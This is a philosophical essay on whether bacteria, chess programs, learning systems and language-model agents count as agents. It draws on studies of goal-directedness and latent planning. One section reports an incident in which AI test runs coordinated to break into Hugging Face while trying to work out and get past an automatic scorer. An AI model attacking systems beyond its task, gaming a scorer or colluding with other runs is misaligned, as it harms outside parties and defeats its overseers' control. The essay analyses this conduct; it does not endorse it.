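Agency can be relative to a frame without depending on someone to choose it, so the regress of interpreters need not return, even if only agents can choose frames. A train can move at thirty metres per second relative to the platform even if the station is empty. Somebody has to choose a frame before measuring the speed, but the train has that speed relative to the platform whether or not anyone does. Likewise, a bacterium may count as an agent relative to a certain boundary, list of goals and standard of adaptation, and this could have been true before there were any people to specify them.

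Philosophers of physics make a similar distinction when they discuss Wigner's friend, a thought experiment in which two observers seem to give conflicting accounts of a measurement. *Wigner's Frame* (2025) points out that if facts are relative to reference frames rather than to individual observers, everyone in the same frame can presumably access the same facts. Similarly, two biologists who agree on a boundary and a list of goals can check each other's verdict on whether a bacterium is an agent.

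The word "observer" is ambiguous too. According to *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers* (2026), some experiments count anything as an observer if it gains information about something else through a suitable interaction. The paper proposes a stricter standard, under which an observer must also use that information to determine what it does next, and so function as an agent. The weaker sense is enough for a test of agency, since Orseau and colleagues' program only has to take in a record of moves and calculate two probabilities.

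Kenton and colleagues' test gives us a reason to say that this program is not an agent. If somebody switched off its computer whenever it answered "agent", it would still do the same calculation and give the same answers. So something that isn't an agent by their test can carry out the other test, and the chain of interpreters can end after a single step.

The program's output for the triangle depends only on the program and the triangle's path. A critic could object that agents wrote the program, chose the four balloons as the possible goals and set the odds to even. Those choices explain why we have this program rather than a different one, but the output would be the same if a random process had produced the same program.

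Frames don't have to come from agents either. A deer treats a wolf as one thing, separate from the branches around it, and responds to where the wolf is heading. The deer inherited this way of dividing up the world rather than choosing it. Natural selection, which isn't an agent, favoured ancestors whose brains divided it this way.

We still need a reason to prefer one frame to another. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's answer, to treat something as an agent when doing so is useful, could become a rule for choosing the frame that predicts or explains best. If "useful" means useful to a device with limited memory and speed, we again have to say why that device matters more than a faster one, which might have no use for attributing goals. The natural answer is that its limits are like ours. That answer refers to people, but only to explain why our concept of agency has these boundaries,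 not what makes a bacterium fall within them.

In practice, we would probably test a frame on clear cases, checking whether it counts people as agents and rocks as non-agents. Orseau and colleagues suggest comparing their program's results with human judgements. This is an evidential circle, but a workable one, like that of the clustering programs. We may still learn something new about the thermostat from a test adjusted to fit the clear cases.

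## What the accounts say about artificial systems

Engineers can copy an artificial system, run it again from the same starting point, and change a single number inside it to see what happens. They can therefore run some tests on machines that philosophers could only imagine running on people. The accounts of agency still disagree about machines, including the chess program.

### Chess programs and systems that learn

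A chess program passes Dennett's test easily, and it passes some stricter ones too. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency as the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. A chess program does this whenever it simulates a move on its internal copy of the board, but a bacterium doesn't simulate anything before it swims. Barandiaran and colleagues would rank the bacterium above the chess program, because the bacterium keeps itself alive by swimming, while nothing the chess program does keeps it running.

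On a functionalist account like Lewis's, whether a chess program has beliefs and desires depends on how much we include in the theory of belief and desire. The program has a record of where the pieces are, which changes when its opponent moves, and a way of scoring positions. If an engineer alters the record, the program chooses moves suited to a position that isn't on the board. If she reverses the scores, it chooses moves likely to lose. So the record plays the role of a belief about the board, and the scoring plays the role of a desire to win. But the program can use its record only to choose moves, whereas a person who believes her queen is in danger can also worry about it or mention it to a friend.

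Suppose the organisers of a tournament change the rules so that whoever gives checkmate loses. The program will keep trying to give checkmate. Its programmers would rewrite it if they heard about the change in time, so by Kenton and colleagues' test the agent is the program together with its programmers, as with the thermostat.

A reinforcement-learning system could discover the new rule by losing, because it would no longer be rewarded for checkmate. It passes Kenton and colleagues' test during training but usually fails it afterwards.

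Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and systems trained by supervised learning are not. In supervised learning, engineers give the system inputs paired with the right outputs and adjust it until its own outputs match. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs, which is enough for agency by Fred Dretske's criteria. But Butlin thinks only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is good for. Suppose one program learns chess by copying grandmasters, and another learns by playing games and getting a reward for each win. Both learn to give up a queen in a certain position, the first because grandmasters did and the second because it led to wins.

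Only the second program seems to be trying to win. Suppose the two programs happen to end up with exactly the same numbers inside. They would then respond in the same way to anything anyone did to them. If only the second is an agent, agency depends on history, which is what made the verdict on Swampman hard to accept.

Dung (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, avoids choosing a single condition. He describes a system's agency along five dimensions:

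| Dimension | What it takes | Dung's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking out certain states in many different situations | Chess programs have it, but pocket calculators don't |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, and learning about the world | Game-playing learning systems have some, but ChatGPT waits for a prompt |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without anyone's help | Robots can have it, but a language model without tools has none |
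| Planning | Having learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others | Reinforcement-learning systems have some |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Humans have it, and perhaps intelligent animals |

Dung thinks a system without any goal-directedness isn't an agent. Like Dennett, he asks whether ascribing goals helps us to predict, understand or control what the system does, and he holds that the patterns this reveals are objective. He wants an account that allows machines to be agents, because one that excluded them couldn't describe how they differ from each other. That is a good reason to use his account to compare machines, but it isn't evidence against Barandiaran and colleagues, who think today's machines lack something that bacteria have.

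Dung discusses another argument of Butlin's, that some learning systems act for reasons. A *model-based* system learns what each action tends to lead to and how valuable each result is, then combines the two to choose an action. So it acts on facts that count in favour of the action, given its goals. Dung replies that this is only a demanding kind of goal-directedness. A person's brain also calculates how to move her arm towards a cup, but she can't reflect on that calculation, and it isn't *her* reason for anything. He proposes that having beliefs, and being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them, is enough for acting intentionally. He leaves open whether there are simpler ways to act intentionally.

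### A language model on its own

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A separate step picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and then the model runs again.

Dung thinks that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex language model is to ascribe to it the goal of predicting text accurately. Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions are harder for such a model to meet. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, conclude that it fails two of them. It lacks individuality, because its own activity doesn't produce it or even change it, and it doesn't generate its own norms. It partly fails the third, because it isn't the lasting source of its interactions.

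Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that the random step in producing a model's answer is not a choice. A model may answer the same question differently when asked twice, but dice are also unpredictable and don't choose how they land. Keshet thinks that an action is someone's own only if they can recognise it as expressing a commitment, as a person who has made a promise knows whether they have kept it.

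Keshet is right that randomness doesn't make something an agent, but something that acts randomly can still be one. The forgetful driver on the motorway, for example, did best by tossing a coin at each exit.

His main argument is that a model's words have only derived intentionality, like the "22°C" on a thermometer. The model has learned how words relate to other words, but it has never encountered the things they stand for. He adds that sampling plays no part in training. That is true when a model learns to predict existing text, but engineers now often then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for text it has generated. By Butlin's criterion, this second stage could turn something that wasn't an agent into one.

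A model's sentences might also be about the world even if the model has no thoughts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Grindrod, who applies Millikan's theory to language models. On this theory, a sentence performs its function by corresponding to some state of affairs. Grindrod thinks that models produce words by exploiting a mapping between their internal states and the world, so what they write can be true or false. But the overview points out that the theory doesn't settle whether the model does this intentionally, and it finds no strong evidence that current systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them.

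Goldstein and Levinstein are somewhat more favourable in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They argue that language models have internal representations by the standards of several philosophical theories. But having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those inconclusive.

### Adding tools and memory

A language model with tools can look up a train, read the timetable and buy a ticket. It no longer needs a person to carry out what it writes, so it gains what Dung calls efficacy. It can also detect when something has gone wrong. If the ticket website has swapped its "buy" and "cancel" buttons, the model can check whether a ticket has arrived and, if not, try the other button, whereas a model without tools would need someone to tell it about the swap.

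By Kenton and colleagues' test, this makes it a better candidate for an agent than the finished chess program. But its *weights*, the numbers that training fixed, don't change when it tries the other button. Its policy never adapts if we count the policy as the complete rule that maps any text to the next word, but it does adapt if we count the policy as the way it buys tickets. Abel and colleagues said we have to make this kind of choice before we can tell whether a system is adaptive.

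*AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses *language agents*, which combine a language model with a memory written in ordinary sentences. Suppose such a system has a note that the shop closes at five and another that it should buy milk. An engineer can change "five" to "nine" and see whether the system puts off the trip. Designers intend these notes to play the roles that beliefs and desires play in everyday psychology, so a functionalist like Lewis has good reason to count them as beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* argues that these systems even have what Fodor called a language of thought, in their case English. It concedes that functionalists who define belief by what scientists discover about the human mind may disagree that these systems have beliefs, since they work so differently from us internally.

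But the notes have no effect unless the model reads them, so even a functionalist has to explain what the notes are about by describing the model's own states.

| Condition | Chess program | Reinforcement-learning system | Language model alone | Language model with tools and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascribing goals predicts it well (Dennett) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its states play the roles of belief and desire (Lewis) | Only in chess | More fully if it models outcomes | Disputed | Its notes may do |
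| It adapts when its actions have different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | No | While it is learning | Only if someone tells it | Yes, if it can see the results |
| It maintains itself by what it does (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No | No | No | Not usually |

The last row depends on what we think a system might maintain. A model doesn't maintain its weights, which stay the same whatever it writes, or its electricity supply, which its owner pays for. But if a chatbot has talked like a cheerful cook for twenty lines, those lines make the next one more likely to sound like a cheerful cook too. The character lasts partly because of its own activity, as the robot's habit of circling a lamp did. To be an agent in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense, the character would also have to act when its survival was at risk, such as by steering the conversation back to food. We could test whether models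 do this reliably.

### Measuring how hard a model tries

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully pursue the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as follows:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

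Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give 15 centimetres on average, the model's abilities would allow 18, and it builds 17. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A less capable model can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs of each task. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement contained a random error. For a 10-centimetre block, the error was typically about a centimetre, but averaging 25 measurements would reduce it to about two millimetres. They first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, to find out how well it could measure.

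Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Most of the models scored below the maximum, and their ranking stayed roughly the same across the tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

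A low score doesn't show that a model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the model to answer briefly and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. The study dates from spring 2025, and newer models may do better.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested one model, GPT-OSS-20B, in mazes drawn with text. The model did no worse when they rotated or reflected a maze. They then blocked the way with a locked door and put a key in the maze. The model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the model collected the key in only 17% of runs.

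This is close to the kind of experiment Kenton and colleagues recommend. The experimenters changed what the key was good for, and the model's behaviour changed too, but not completely. In the maze without a door, 75% of the model's wrong moves were towards the useless key. Another maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in a matching maze without a key.

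We could say that the model wants to reach the goal and, to a lesser extent, wants keys. Or we could say that it only wants to reach the goal, and that keys distract it. To help explain such mistakes, Arghal and colleagues also trained programs to recover a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity, including where the model and the goal were. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. So a move that is wrong in the maze may be right according to the model's map, and Dennett would explain a mistake that came from a false belief in the same way.

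In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. They mainly criticise an earlier measure of how well we can predict a system by assuming that it makes the best choices for some goal. If a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so we can't distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about. They accept that Everitt and colleagues' correction for ability could in theory deal with some cases like this.

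They think it is harder to say exactly what a goal is. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The problem gets worse if two mice compete for the cheese. A mouse that moves away from it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The other mouse has to guess which, while the first guesses what the other will do. Working through guesses about guesses soon takes too much calculation.

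Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something doesn't show that it is absent. The question about the cheese shows that a goal may have no single correct description, as with Jones and Brown's interpretations of Ella. But the mouse is going after food in all three descriptions. To show that whether it has a goal at all depends on the observer, Rajcic and Søgaard would need an equally good description in which it isn't pursuing anything.

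### Plans that cause words

Causal accounts of action require a model's plan to cause what the model does, so it isn't enough for researchers to find a map or a plan inside it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A program reading the model's internal activity could probably predict many of the later numbers, but the model doesn't need a plan to write them.

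They therefore set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word. The same representation must also cause it to write earlier text that prepares for the word.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, using tools that break a model's activity into *features*, each of which tends to respond to a single concept. One test asks the model to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" and not "a", the model must already have selected a word like "accountant". In the largest model, which has 14 billion weights, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote "an".

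They then intervened on these features. When a model had correctly chosen "an", setting its planning features to zero made "an" less likely. When it had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. Boosting random features didn't have this effect. The interventions made almost no difference when "a" was correct, perhaps because "a" is so much more common that the models choose it without planning.

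The models did worse at rhyming. Hanna and Ameisen gave them the first lines of couplets and changed the rhyme features before the second line began. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but they didn't seem to plan the words leading up to it. When the researchers removed the last word, the new line was no better than the original at leading the model to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found that a feature for "rabbit" shaped the whole of a line ending in that word.

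*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information that researchers can read from a model from information that the model uses. It finds that a model can contain clear information about what it will write later, even when there is no place in the model where changing that information changes what it writes.

Even the successful cases meet only some of a causal theorist's requirements. The "accountant" features had a much weaker effect when Hanna and Ameisen froze the model's other features, so their effect depends largely on intermediate steps, including features for choosing "a" or "an". That makes the case more like an ordinary action than like the climber's slip, in which his nervousness made him let go. But the "accountant" features seem to represent accountants generally, whether or not the model is planning to mention one. Davidson also requires a desire, and nothing in the experiment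 corresponds to wanting to write the word.

### Which thing is the agent?

A company may use one set of weights to talk to millions of people at once. When we ask whether "the model" is an agent, we could mean the weights, one running copy, the character someone talks to, or a group of copies.

A language model's weights are a file, which does nothing while it sits on a disk. A running copy is more active, but it may not match the thing people think they are talking to. A company can send each message in a conversation to a different computer, and one computer can handle many conversations.

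Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of a conversation. He calls them *quasi-agents*, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He uses the prefix to say that we can interpret a system as believing something without deciding whether it has a mind. His proposal fits the way we predict chatbots' behavior. If you mention that you are allergic to nuts, a chatbot may leave nuts out of its recipes for the rest of the conversation, but not in a separate conversation without access to that memory. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account describes the mechanics of the conversation and leaves out experience. The objection matters less if, as Dung holds, we can explain what agency is without mentioning consciousness.

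Shanahan treats what a chatbot writes as role play, and suggests that it may be playing a distribution of characters at once. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a chatbot says it has thought of an object, and you ask questions until you give up. It then names an object that fits all its answers. If you run the last step again, it may name a different object that fits just as well, because the system never chose one, even though the character it was playing had.

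An actor playing Hamlet is an agent with his own reasons for being on stage, even though we predict his next line from what Hamlet wants. A language model may have no such actor behind its characters, but a character can still have real effects. If a model with access to your bank account plays a thief and empties it, you lose the money even if the thief is fictional. The role then helps to control what happens, as the story about Gilbert does when his robot uses it to find its charger.

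### Counting the agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of runs and meant to keep them separate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts each run as an agent. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

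METR judged that the runs were mainly trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. They had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as METR knows, it wouldn't have. If they had known this, they could simply have handed in the answers, so their behaviour makes much more sense if we ascribe a false belief to them, as Dennett's method allows.

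The evidence for these motives is what the runs wrote to each other and in their reasoning before acting. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long records, so they left much of the analysis to other language models, which they describe as often unreliable. To trust the results, METR had to know whether these interpretations were accurate, which people can check against the records without deciding whether the models doing the analysis were agents.

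The number of agents depends on what we count. The runs used several models, so counting sets of weights would give far fewer than METR's 1,200. METR's count fits the messages better, because runs used separate names, asked one another for help, and called others with the same task their "exact duplicates". One of the main organisers had the same task as the run that started the message board, became that run's designated successor, and chose a name to distinguish the two.

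But some runs risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. This is hard to explain if each run wanted only to pass its own task. We could say each run had some concern for the others, or we could treat the whole group as one agent with one goal. The single-agent description easily predicts the sacrifices, but it doesn't explain why about 500 of the 1,200 stayed out of the attack. By Dennett's measure, both the individual runs and the group may have real patterns, and which we need depends on what we are trying to predict.

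### Who is responsible?

The number of agents matters if we want to hold something responsible. Sripada explains in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* that an agent is morally responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish them for it. If the runs are the responsible agents, most of them had ended before anyone could blame them. If the weights are, deleting them as punishment would also end runs that had nothing to do with the attack.

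Being an agent isn't enough for responsibility. A cat is an agent, but we don't hold it morally responsible for killing a bird. Keshet requires the capacity to take one's actions as one's own and to answer for them, and he concludes that responsibility for language models remains with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them. This part of his argument doesn't depend on whether the models' words have derived intentionality. A chatbot's apology is weak evidence that it can answer for its actions, because it can apologize equally well for something that another run did. Better evidence would be a system that remembered what it had done, gave the reasons it had actually acted on, and behaved differently afterwards.

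Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current systems aren't genuine agents, because they work within rigid limits set by pre-programmed objectives. The Hugging Face incident makes the limits look less rigid. OpenAI hadn't asked for the attack, and the reasoning in some runs identified it as outside the task. But people had chosen the score that the systems were trying to get, so Formosa and colleagues could say that the objective was still not the systems' own.

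### Does moral status depend on the observer?

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. They thought that either might be enough for a system to have *moral status*, which means that it matters morally for its own sake, and that AI companies should start preparing for that possibility.

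*AI Wellbeing* strengthens the case based on agency by arguing that a wide range of theories imply that language agents can have beliefs and desires. On some theories of wellbeing, a life goes better when more of one's desires are satisfied. If the paper and these theories are right, language agents can be better or worse off. But Butlin says in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that *sentience*, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is arguably sufficient for moral status and may be necessary. If it is necessary, language agents that have desires but are not sentient have no moral status.

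If agency gives something a moral claim, and Abel and colleagues are right that whether something is an agent depends on a frame, then what we owe to a system seems to depend on the frame too. If each run in the Hugging Face incident was an agent, stopping them all ended about 1,200 agents. If the agents were the models, stopping the runs may have ended none, because OpenAI could run the same weights again.

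It would be strange if this meant different observers had different obligations. Dennett's Martians can predict a stockbroker's movements without thinking of him as wanting anything, but that doesn't make it all right for them to kill him. Likewise, if a system has a moral claim on its users, an engineer can't escape it by learning to predict the system from its weights.

Relativity to a frame doesn't have this consequence, because it doesn't let each observer choose the frame that suits her. A driver's speed is relative to a frame, but he can't get out of a speeding fine by pointing out that he wasn't moving relative to his car, because the law specifies which frame to use. Morality might also specify a frame, and the right one would depend on why agency matters. If it matters because agents can have their desires frustrated, we should draw the boundaries around whatever has the desires.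 Any reasonable boundary gives nearly the same answer for a person, but for a language model we would have to decide whether a desire belongs to a conversation, a character, a set of weights or a group.

A critic could reply that people invented speed limits, and that on some views they invented morality too. If so, moral status might depend on observers after all, but it would depend on what a whole community had settled on. A single engineer couldn't change it by looking at a system differently, just as a driver can't change the speed limit that way.
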